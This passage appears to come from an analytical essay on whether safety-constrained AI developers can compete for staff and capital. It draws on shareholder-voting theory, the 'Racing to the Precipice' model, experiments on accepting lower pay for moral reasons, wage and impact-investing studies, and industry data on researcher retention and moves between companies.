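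Investors also have little reason to sell. Under the paper's assumptions, nobody sells unless some investors value the harm avoided at three-quarters or more of the cost of cleaning up. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, those investors would need a λ of at least 0.04, meaning they would give up 19 cents to spare other people less than $5 of harm. In a vote, the proposal would pass even if voters would give up the same 19 cents only for a gain to others of about $331 million. Investors who promise to sell may also break their word, because once enough firms have become clean, an ethical investor can make more money by quietly buying shares in the dirty ones.

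Still, exit has advantages when most owners are selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing. Campaigns to leave a company also attract publicity and may change what other people care about, an effect the model leaves out. The publicity can help bad causes as well as good ones. Even within the model, exit sometimes pushes firms into reforms that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Voting is of little use against a less constrained AI developer that is privately owned. Broccardo and colleagues point out that engagement is not feasible where a company is private or one person holds most of the votes. In their model, small, diversified shareholders are the most likely to vote in the public interest, but they have no shares in a private company. Outsiders are left with exit, which is weaker than voting, and the insiders with large stakes are the least likely in the model to vote in the public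 interest.

### Whether only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier

The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an audio version of an Effective Altruism Forum essay, makes a stronger claim than any of these models: "Only Profit-Maximizers Stay At The Frontier". It argues that investors and suppliers of computing power have great leverage over AI developers and need to justify enormous spending, so they force the leading companies to maximize profit. The companies then evade or abandon their unusual legal structures, discard internal safety policies that become inconvenient, and lobby against regulation or try to shape it in their favour. The essay concludes that people worried about AI should expect less from the companies' governance and look more critically at their policy work.

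Broccardo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to take the claim seriously. If anyone can start a firm, competition drives the value of an ordinary firm down to the cost of setting it up. A firm that has promised to behave better is worth less than that, so a founder without money of her own cannot finance it. Once a firm exists, however, it has already paid its start-up costs and can earn more than it needs to stay open, so it can spend part of the difference on good behaviour without going out of business.

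The dispute therefore depends partly on how often a developer has to go back to investors. A software company that has finished its main product could fund itself from revenue for years. A developer that has to raise a larger sum for each generation of models is repeatedly in the position of a founder seeking money, and each new group of investors can demand that it give up some restraint. Enough revenue to pay for the next generation would free it from investors' pressure, though the people who control the computing power might still exert similar pressure.

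Even then, the essay's conclusion is stronger than its reasons support. To stay at the frontier, a company has to make enough money to attract the staff and capital it needs, which may be less than the most it could make. In the example where 30 people are enough, the constrained firm gives up a fifth of its output and survives indefinitely. The conclusion would hold if the minimum scale were so high that the firm needed staff and investors who would accept no sacrifice, but the essay mostly assumes this rather than showing it.

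### A race in which safety costs speed

The sorting example assumes that several firms can prosper doing frontier work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes instead that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins the whole contest. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

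Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Every team in this model would suffer from a disaster, so a team that cuts corners does so because it fears losing, not because it is indifferent to the danger.

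Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks, yet cutting safety by a given amount improves its chances as much as before.

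The table shows the probability of disaster when the maximum capability is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

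More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. They can make it less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

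An AI company founded to be careful usually raises the risk if it ends up behaving like the others, because it adds a competitor. In the first row, with an enmity of 1, a fifth team raises the risk from 75% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

"Racing to the Precipice" does not consider a team whose governance commits it to full safety whatever its rivals do, but its assumptions imply what would happen. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. In the ordinary race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, just low enough to deter its rival, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader had bound itself to full safety, the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.8. The constrained team would lose, but the risk would fall to about 20% because the rival could win without neglecting safety as much.

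With a lead of 0.8, the same commitment would increase the risk. An ordinary leader could win with a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. A leader bound to full safety would be overtaken by a rival willing to lower its safety to just under 0.2, and the risk would be about 80%. On these assumptions, an inflexible constraint is most useful in a close race and dangerous for a firm that is far ahead. In this model, a constrained firm can also affect its rivals without beating them, contrary to what the sorting example implies.

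All of this depends on a simple model in which teams choose their precautions once, safety always slows them down, and a rival knows exactly how much risk it needs to take. A rival that misjudged the race or expected others to cheat might cut its precautions more than it needed to.

### Customers, imitators and indispensable staff

Safety may attract customers. In the sorting example, if buyers paid the constrained firm enough extra to raise the value of each researcher's output from $8 million to $10 million, the seventy researchers who care only about pay would have no reason to prefer the rival. If buyers paid more than that, the constrained firm could hire anyone it wanted. A hospital or bank might well pay more, out of self-interest, for a system that does not leak its data or make serious mistakes.

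Buyers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Broccardo and colleagues find that consumer boycotts have the same limits as divestment, because selfish customers buy more of the dirty product when others avoid it. Boycotts can still work better, since investors may be quicker to buy unwanted shares than customers are to buy more of a product. So commercial pressure is likely to reward reliability and privacy, which customers notice, more than precautions against terrorism or a catastrophe.

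A safety-minded leader might also change how the rest of the industry behaves. In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 if its enmity is 1, and 0.6 if its enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and a leader is in a good position to propose these. In the table, halving enmity removes the risk entirely when there are two teams and they know neither their own capability nor each other's.

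Restraint can spread through imitation too. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, each investor who gives up shares in dirty companies gives others more reason to follow. Persuading one large fund may bring in all socially responsible investors if they care enough; otherwise, the fund acts alone. Developers might follow a careful leader in the same way, although the model does not cover them. The leader would have to stay ahead long enough for others to follow, which may require building the systems it is worried about.

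Prosocial staff have the most power when their skills are scarce and few employers can operate without them. Suppose frontier work takes 80 people, and one less constrained firm employs all 100 researchers, 30 of whom are prosocial. Those 30 are too few to start a frontier firm, but they can close this one by quitting together, leaving only 70. The high minimum scale that keeps a small constrained firm out of the market therefore gives the same people a veto inside a large one. Broccardo and colleagues similarly find that when many workers face a single employer, a large enough group of boycotters can force it to become clean without losing anything themselves, since the firm pays for the change and they keep their jobs.

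The threat fails if the firm can train replacements or the thirty cannot stay united. Carrying it out is also expensive for them. If each loses pay of $10 million a year and will sacrifice at most $3 million, they can stay out for a little over three and a half months, so an employer with enough cash for four months can wait them out if it expects them to have no other income.

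## Experiments on giving up pay or returns for a cause

A constrained firm's ability to hire depends on how many people would accept lower pay to work there, and how much lower. Salary records are a poor guide to this, because employers that differ in conduct also differ in hours, prestige and prospects. An experimenter can offer everyone the same job and vary only what people know about the employer, or only the harm the job does.

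### What a good reputation saves an employer

For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. She recruited 500 American workers and kept 434 after removing duplicates and careless answers. Only some of them read about the company's gifts to charity. She then asked which payments, from 0 to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. A randomly drawn payment determined who got the job and what it paid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating their price.

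Workers who had read about the charity programme would accept 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. That 11% gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Workers with a perfect rating from past employers reacted much more strongly. Those who had not read about the programme wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, while those who had read about it wanted less than a cent more. This is encouraging for a firm that needs the best people, but fewer than 30 workers with perfect ratings were in the group that had not read about the programme.

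Burbano's second experiment involved larger sums. A real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers, and told some applicants that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Those applicants bid $73 on average, while the rest bid $131. There were only 79 bidders, so a few high bids affected the result a good deal. When Burbano removed the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders, the gap fell from $57 to about $30. The message also promised customers excellent service, and she could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message. A bid also doesn't show the lowest pay a freelancer would accept, since a freelancer who likes the look of a company may bid low to improve her chances.

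The workers' motives matter as much as the size of the discount, because a selfish worker would also accept less from an honest employer. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, nearly half of those who read about the charity programme agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer. Workers who took it as a sign that the company would treat them well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. Workers who said the programme made them feel good asked for only about a cent less after Burbano controlled for their other opinions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are correlations, and Burbano is cautious about the conclusion, but they suggest that many workers were thinking of their own treatment. If so, an AI developer could get the same discount by treating its staff well, without giving up any risky product.

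Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The company replied by email with a randomly chosen wage of $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the versions of the email had four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities, such as ones improving access to education for poor children, and that the company charged them only what the work cost.

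Offering $15 an hour instead of $11 raised the application rate by about 32%, and the four-sentence message raised it by about 24%. If applications increase steadily with pay, the message attracted as many applicants as an extra $3 an hour would have, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the wage. The applicants did not give up that money, because the company offered the same wages with and without the message. Hedblom and colleagues also found that the message and the higher wage reinforced each other, so a firm that relied on its reputation to pay less would lose some of the combined effect.

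The company hired 170 of the applicants, chosen at random within each group, to describe street photographs for ten days. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that the people attracted by the message worked faster and more accurately, so that each unit of work cost about 25% less. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of who applied from the effect of reminders during the job. If the estimate is right, a public-spirited employer does not have to settle for weaker staff, as it would if its mission appealed mainly to people with few other offers.

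Neither of these employers closely resembles a constrained firm. A company can give to charity or charge a school programme less and still sell its most profitable product. In the sorting example from the theory of competition, a researcher's pay fell by a fifth because the firm turned work down. Recruits to such a firm have to want the restraint itself, even when a rival offers more.

### Who takes harmful work

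Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested the sorting idea from the other side, by making a job harmful and watching who would still do it. In their model a worker takes a job if

wage − effort − (aversion × perceived immorality) ≥ value of the next best option

In the model, each job has a level of perceived immorality, and people differ in how averse they are to it. The model predicts that immoral jobs will pay more to compensate if enough people dislike doing wrong, and that the least averse people will take them.

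The first experiment took place in Zurich in 2017 with 240 participants. It began with a game to measure how averse each person was to lying for money. Participants saw a die roll and reported a number to someone else, earning one Swiss franc (about a dollar) more for each extra point they reported. If the other person believed a false report, that person earned nothing and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, lost the price of one malaria treatment. Schneider and colleagues classed 27.5% of the participants as "immoral" types because they lied at least once to raise their own pay and never lied in a way that lowered it. Nearly all the others told the truth every time. The two groups could more gently be called "less scrupulous" and "scrupulous".

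The participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for the job of recommending one of ten options to a "client", a passer-by whom the experimenters recruited later. Nine options gave the client a franc and paid for one more malaria treatment. The tenth gave the client nothing and took a treatment away. In the neutral markets, participants competed to recommend one of the nine, while in the harmful markets they competed to recommend the tenth and assure the client in writing that it would save the most children. Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

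In each round, participants either stayed out or named the wage they wanted, and a computer playing six employers hired those who asked for the least. To represent effort, a worker's first job in a round cost 2.50 francs and a second cost 5.50. The computer's demand and these costs were the same in every market, so any difference in wages had to come from the workers' reluctance.

In the neutral markets almost everyone asked for work in every round, and wages settled near the 2.90 francs that standard theory predicts. In the harmful markets, the less scrupulous asked for work 91% of the time and the scrupulous 62%. About a fifth of the scrupulous never asked. Wages there averaged 2.58 francs more than in the neutral markets, and the gap grew over the rounds, even though those who refused could see how much the others were earning.

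At the wages that emerged, someone who stayed out gave up only about 2 to 3 francs a round, or 30 to 50 francs over the session. Schneider and colleagues note that people who stayed out turned down the job even at 50 francs, the highest wage anyone could request. But a request that high would hardly ever have succeeded, so participants lost almost nothing by not making it. The refusals are therefore good evidence that people would give up a few francs a round, but only weak evidence that they would give up 50.

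The refusals also prevented some harm. The harmful markets filled just under four jobs a round on average, compared with about five in the neutral ones, because only a few of the computer's employers were willing to pay high wages. An AI developer with generous investors might pay high enough wages to fill every job.

### Refusing when someone else will do it

The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway was weak in that experiment, since a worker who stayed out might leave a job undone. Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2023, with 354 participants, designed so that the excuse was true. Each group of six competed for exactly four special jobs a round, and computer workers would fill any that people refused to do for less than 15 francs, so all four would be done whatever a participant decided.

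In the harmful version of the job, workers sent Americans a false statement playing down the number of children killed by guns. They also moved donations from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against them. Few of the Zurich participants liked this task, and only 11.6% considered it ethical to increase the NRA's donation at Everytown's expense. In the helpful version, workers sent the true statement and moved money the other way. A neutral version involved harmless statements and plastic bricks. Anyone who did not get a special job did ordinary neutral work at a fixed wage.

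Workers with the harmful job could pay 0.20 francs of their own to reduce the standard transfer from 0.60 francs to 0.40. Workers with the helpful job could pay the same amount to raise their transfer from 0.40 to 0.60. The computer workers never paid. Someone who cared only about results should have found the two jobs equally attractive, because each offered the same chance to improve the outcome at the same price. She might even have taken the harmful job to keep it away from someone who would do more harm.

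Scrupulous participants applied for the harmful job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for less scrupulous participants. They also asked for higher wages to do it, averaging 1.98 francs compared with 1.13. For the helpful job, the two groups applied equally often and asked for about the same wage. One participant in a harmful session asked to leave and forfeited substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the final donations.

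The table gives the share of rounds in which each group had at least one of the jobs, calculated from Schneider and colleagues' regression results.

| Experiment and job | Scrupulous | Less scrupulous |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria, neutral | 83% | 83% |
| Malaria, harmful | 50% | 76% |
| Guns, neutral | 59% | 67% |
| Guns, helpful | 59% | 64% |
| Guns, harmful | 44% | 65% |

Only the gaps for the harmful jobs are too large to be easily explained by chance. They confirm that sorting happens, but it is far from complete. Assuming the harmful malaria markets had the same mix of people as the whole experiment, the less scrupulous made up 27.5% of the available workers and about 37% of those hired in a typical round. Most of the people who gave the bad advice had passed the honesty test.

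In the second experiment, scrupulous participants still stayed out about a fifth of the time, which counts against the strongest form of the replacement excuse, in which everyone stops refusing once refusal is useless. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike taking part in something wrong, however much or little difference their own part makes. Some of them may still have accepted the excuse. In the malaria experiment, where staying out could prevent harm, scrupulous participants stayed out 38% of the time even though it cost them several times as much. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways, including the cause and the alternative work on offer, for that comparison to measure the excuse's effect.

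This kind of conscience can both help and hurt a constrained AI developer. It makes a rival pay more for recruits, even when refusing to join the rival does not slow it down. In the gun experiment, the harmful job paid about half a franc more than the helpful or neutral ones. But the same reluctance can keep careful people out of an industry they could improve from within. A researcher who thinks all work on the most capable systems is wrong may avoid the constrained firm as well as its rival, even if she agrees that the constrained firm does less damage.

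The helpful job also paid no less than the neutral one, and scrupulous participants were no keener on it than anyone else. A constrained firm may therefore gain less from being seen as good than from its rival being seen as bad. This appears to conflict with the wage discounts that Burbano found. Perhaps her workers knew little about the employer and took its charity as a sign that it would pay them fairly, whereas the Zurich participants knew exactly what they would receive and so had no self-interested reason to value an employer's good character.

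Schneider and colleagues also looked for sorting outside the laboratory. A few days before the malaria experiment, its participants rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies in Switzerland. Other people rated how immoral each industry and company was. The less scrupulous participants were more willing than the scrupulous to work for companies and industries rated as immoral, such as tobacco and weapons, while the two groups differed little over neutral ones. People who did more of the harmful work in the laboratory also said they were more willing to work in industries rated as immoral. These were only stated preferences, but the questionnaire asked about jobs before it mentioned morality, so participants had no obvious reason to give answers that fitted the theory. Swiss wages are also higher in industries that people rate as immoral.

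### How people behave after they are hired

A company's governance depends on its staff long after they are hired. Someone who joined out of concern for safety still has to report a flaw that will delay a release, or turn down a shortcut that nobody would notice. Participants in the gun experiment faced a small version of that choice, and the outcome surprised Schneider and colleagues.

As expected, scrupulous workers paid the 0.20 francs to improve the result more often (40% of the time) than less scrupulous workers (16%). But workers in the harmful job paid about 34% of the time, twice as often as workers in the helpful job, even though the harmful job attracted more of the less scrupulous workers.

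Higher wages may explain part of this, because people with more money can better afford to be generous. When Schneider and colleagues compared workers at similar wages, the gap between the two jobs fell from 17 to 10 percentage points and could have been due to chance. They suggest the rest might come from "moral cleansing", in which people who feel they have done wrong try to make up for it, or "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves a lapse. The experiment did not test either explanation directly.

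Moral licensing, in which doing good makes people feel freer to behave badly, could be a weakness in a company that recruits for its mission. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer engaged in socially responsible activity. Further treatments suggested that moral licensing was the reason. An engineer who thinks her employer is more careful than its competitors might similarly feel less need to be careful herself.

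Other experiments found better behaviour. On days when Hedblom and colleagues reminded their data-entry staff that the work was for a charitable client, the staff worked faster and took fewer breaks, with no sign of lower quality. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that telling online workers about their employer's charitable giving made them more willing to do extra work, particularly those with a prosocial outlook. The effect of a mission on conduct therefore seems to vary with the task and the kind of lapse it allows, so a constrained firm could not safely replace its internal checks with its employees' good intentions.

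### From a few francs to an AI salary

The experiments support the direction of the sorting argument. But for AI developers the argument depends on how much people give up, and the amounts in these experiments are tiny. The people in Zurich who gave up 30 to 50 francs did so in one session, while the researchers in the sorting example gave up $2 million every year.

If people will give up a fixed percentage of their pay, Burbano's 11% discount on Mechanical Turk would be too small to cover the 20% pay cut in the sorting example, while the value of the four sentences in Hedblom and colleagues' emails would just about cover it. The constrained firm's survival would then be a close call that depends on which of these two modest estimates, both from clerical work, is used. If people will instead give up only a fixed sum, such as the price of a holiday, no constrained firm could compete with an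 offer that is millions of dollars higher.

Wealth might make people more generous than either calculation suggests. Someone who already earns $8 million has little practical need for another $2 million, whereas 40 francs is a good deal of money to a student. In the gun experiment, a doubling of the market wage was associated with a rise of about 13 percentage points in the share of workers who paid to improve the result. But the price of doing so stayed at 0.20 francs however high the wage. In AI, rivals that drive up salaries make researchers richer but also raise the price of turning down a job.

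A second difficulty is that participants knew exactly what harm they were doing. They had read about malaria in children and knew from the instructions that choosing the bad option meant one fewer treatment. AI researchers disagree about whether the systems they build will cause a catastrophe, prevent one or do neither. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a worker who believes that a job is harmless has no qualms about it, however strong her aversion to doing wrong, and will work for whichever firm pays more.

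Researchers may therefore sort by what they believe about AI more than by how much they care about other people. The less constrained firm might then employ many honest people who would never deceive a client about a malaria fund but who think fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. They could help constrain the firm if it tried to conceal an accident, because the wrongdoing would be plain, but they would do little to resist a risk they did not believe in. A firm could also recruit such people by persuading them that its products were safe, which might cost less than higher salaries or real precautions. Schneider and colleagues make a similar point about tobacco companies, whose image campaigns have been aimed partly at recruits.

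The participants in these experiments were also very different from the people an AI developer needs. They came from a university subject pool in Zurich, websites for casual online work and job advertisements for data-entry clerks. Researchers at leading AI companies have already chosen their field, often after turning down others. People with the deepest objections may have left or never joined, in which case those who remain would give up less than the Zurich participants did. But some joined because they were worried about the technology, and they might give up much more. These experiments can't show which group is larger.

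AI researchers are also harder to replace than the workers in a six-person laboratory market. One who refuses may delay a whole project, so she has a better reason to refuse than anyone in the gun experiment had. Her employer also has more reason to offer her extra money to set aside her objections, because she is hard to replace.

Reputation may also matter more in the AI industry than in these experiments. Schneider and colleagues showed each participant's photograph beside a record of the jobs they had taken, but the participants were mostly strangers who were unlikely to meet again. A researcher's friends and colleagues will know for years where she has worked. Their disapproval of a less constrained firm could deter her from joining it even when an appeal to distant harms would not, but if they admire whoever builds the most capable system, their opinion would push her towards that firm.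 None of these experiments included investors, whose money a constrained developer also needs, and people who invest in a private company through a fund can often do so without friends or colleagues knowing.

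## Market data on pay, job moves and investment

Records of real wages and investments cover whole careers and billions of dollars, while laboratory experiments offered participants only a few francs. But these records cannot isolate the effect of an employer's conduct as an experiment can. The most careful studies come from outside AI and deal with environmental and social aims. The data on AI developers are mainly counts of employees moving between companies, compiled by firms that have their own reasons for collecting them.

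### Lower wages in cleaner industries

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used pay records for Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people in an online survey how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, and counted the top fifth as sustainable. They compared men's pay in sustainable and other industries within the same narrowly defined occupation and year. They focused on men because military enlistment tests had recorded their cognitive and other skills, which wage data usually omit.

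Men in the sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar men elsewhere. The gap was about 13% in occupations that exist in nearly every industry, and about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of industry. When the economists ranked industries by greenhouse gas emissions instead of by opinion, the gap was 6% to 7%.

Cleaner employers might pay less because they offer better careers or an easier life. With better careers, pay would catch up later, but a sizeable gap remained after more than ten years in the job. With an easier life, staff would work shorter hours, but a Swedish labour survey showed no sign of this. Dirty industries might also pay well for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as high profits. Krueger and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing companies within the same industry, and found that those with the best environmental ratings paid about 4%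 less. They concede that none of their tests is decisive alone.

The 4% figure is closest to the choice an AI researcher faces, since someone deciding between Anthropic and Meta stays in the same industry. It is far below the 20% pay cut in the sorting example. In a 2021 draft, Krueger and colleagues found a larger gap among highly skilled workers, which is mildly encouraging for an employer of elite researchers.

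However, a wage gap does not measure the most that people would give up. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who want coffee in the break room and women who want tea. If both cost the employer the same, neither preference affects anyone's pay. Some of the Swedes might have accepted a 20% pay cut if they had needed to, but the usual cut was smaller. A constrained AI developer needs only enough unusually committed workers who would accept a large cut, and a national average cannot reveal how many of them there are.

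### Lower returns for a social purpose

In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) studied about 24,000 investments made between 1995 and 2014 in 4,659 venture capital and similar funds. Of these funds, 159 were "impact funds", which told investors they had social or environmental aims as well as financial ones. Impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than comparable funds.

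Investors who earned a low return may have hoped for more, so the low return alone doesn't show that they knowingly gave up money. The economists therefore estimated the return that an investor could have expected at the outset, and looked at which funds each investor chose from those raising money in the same year. From these choices, they estimated that investors would accept an expected return 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower from an impact fund. Over ten years, a drop in the annual return from 10% to 7% would reduce the final value of a $100 investment from $259 to $197.

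These investors would have been generous enough for the constrained developer in the earlier example, which needed people willing to accept two points less. But impact funds made up only about 3% of the funds in the study, and not all of their investors were acting out of conviction. Investors with their own mission, such as foundations and development organizations, accepted 3.4 to 6.2 points less. Banks, insurers and public pension funds also accepted less, but they had other motives. American banks can use such investments to comply with the Community Reinvestment Act, a law on serving local communities, while pension funds may want to please state politicians. Barber and colleagues associate political or regulatory pressure with a sacrifice of 2.3 to 3.3 points. Investors whose legal duties restricted them from pursuing non-financial aims were less willing to sacrifice returns.

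Some of this apparently private generosity therefore depended on public rules. Legislators who wanted more patient investment in careful AI developers could encourage it the same way, without regulating the developers.

The estimate could overstate investors' generosity if they were too optimistic about impact funds, but Barber and colleagues tried different models of what investors expected and still found that they accepted lower expected returns. Their preliminary breakdown by type of fund is less encouraging for AI. Investors gave up the most in returns for environmental aims, poverty relief, and support for women and minorities, but no reliably measurable amount for small businesses or for health and education. The economists suggest that people pay more for a public good than for something that might make money anyway. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be a public good, but investors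 who buy into a leading AI developer also hope to make a great deal of money.

### Pay offers and retention at AI developers

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new AI unit by making personal offers to researchers at rival companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* puts the industry's largest pay packages at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly more than a billion. Large offers also spread beyond the leading developers. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, heard that the coding company Cursor had attracted one intern with a $20 million package. These figures come from rivals and unnamed sources, and receiving the full amount may depend on staying for years.

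Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues whom Meta had not approached. In Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, he says that some staff would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, because Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission". Altman also claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Neither man is a neutral witness, because both were trying to keep their staff and impress recruits. At least two researchers left Anthropic for Meta.

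Two outside firms have published counts. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks careers partly to help the companies it funds recruit. Zeki Data, a British data company, gave its analysis exclusively to Fortune, where it also served as publicity for the company. Nolan (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The table compares the firms' results.

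| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalFire: share of staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later | 80% | 67% | 64% | 78% (DeepMind) | TechRepublic |
| SignalFire: engineers hired for each one who left, mid-2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 | Mint |
| Zeki: researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one who left, 2025 unless stated | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | about 2 (DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) | Nolan |

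Anthropic leads on every measure, but the size of its lead depends on the data source and the jobs it covers. Its ratio of hires to departures is eight times as high in Zeki's data as in SignalFire's. Fast growth also inflates the ratio, because new recruits have had little time to leave.

Retention does not follow governance closely. DeepMind, which belongs to Google and has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did. Contracts may explain some of DeepMind's retention. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete clauses, which stop departing staff from joining a competitor.

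SignalFire also found that a move by an engineer from OpenAI to Anthropic was eight times as likely as a move in the opposite direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. If these figures compare numbers of moves, the larger companies would have lost more people simply because they had more employees. SignalFire attributes part of the imbalance to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

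None of these figures covers xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk. SignalFire (2026) includes it only in a combined profile of six AI developers, whose staffing increasingly resembles that of big technology companies. xAI would be a useful comparison for Anthropic because it is also young and well funded but has no similar trust.

### What researchers were moving towards

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan. They did not all choose a constrained firm, and if the mission had been the main attraction, Meta should have attracted far fewer of them. The five current and former DeepMind staff whom Fortune interviewed mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies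 went public, but Nolan does not report safety as a reason.

Money has also drawn people away from firms with a mission. Daniel Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company named for its aim, with the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Renbarger and Weber write that Gross and a colleague, Nat Friedman, then left for "fat paydays at Meta". They also report that two co-founders of another start-up, Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI, perhaps because a larger company was less risky.

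Researchers need computing power as well as pay, because they cannot test ideas about large models without it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites people close to OpenAI who said executives refused computing time to researchers outside language models, or granted too little to be useful. Several senior staff left over the company's growing concentration on ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power. At DeepMind, researchers who had joined to do open-ended science found that Google wanted them to build products and had made it harder to publish. People who leave for such reasons care about more than money, but their concern is their own work, which a less constrained firm can also offer.

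Financial gain is the hardest motive to separate from commitment to the mission, because at Anthropic the two have favored the same choices. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in May 2025 the company offered to buy back some of its staff's shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes a second purchase in April 2026 at $25.91 a share; seven months later, the public paid $83 a share.

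An employee with $10 million of shares at the April price would therefore have had $32 million at the November price. Even if she cared nothing about safety, a rival would have had to offer her an extra $22 million to make up for leaving. The gain was uncertain and restrictions on selling would have delayed it, but refusing a large offer from Meta might have been a good investment rather than a sacrifice. The same newspaper reports that Anthropic's outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion in June 2026. That averages more than $18 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September, although the company has not disclosed how the options are distributed.

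Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in Mint that people want to work wherever the best model is, so the flow of staff may reverse when another company takes the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thinks that Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's for part of the third quarter of 2026, so job moves in that quarter could help to test Shamos's explanation. If Anthropic kept attracting OpenAI's staff even then, its mission would be a more plausible explanation for the moves. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is for 2025, so it does not cover that quarter.

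### What employees have asked for

Open letters give more direct evidence of what staff believe. The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". They asked for better whistleblower protection so that staff could take concerns outside the company. Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that 11 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind.

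Thirteen people are a tiny share of the industry, but they knew such structures from the inside. They came close to the Harvard Law Review chapter's conclusion a year before the chapter appeared, though for a different reason. In their letter, they blamed the companies' incentives, whereas the chapter stresses that staff and investors can go elsewhere.

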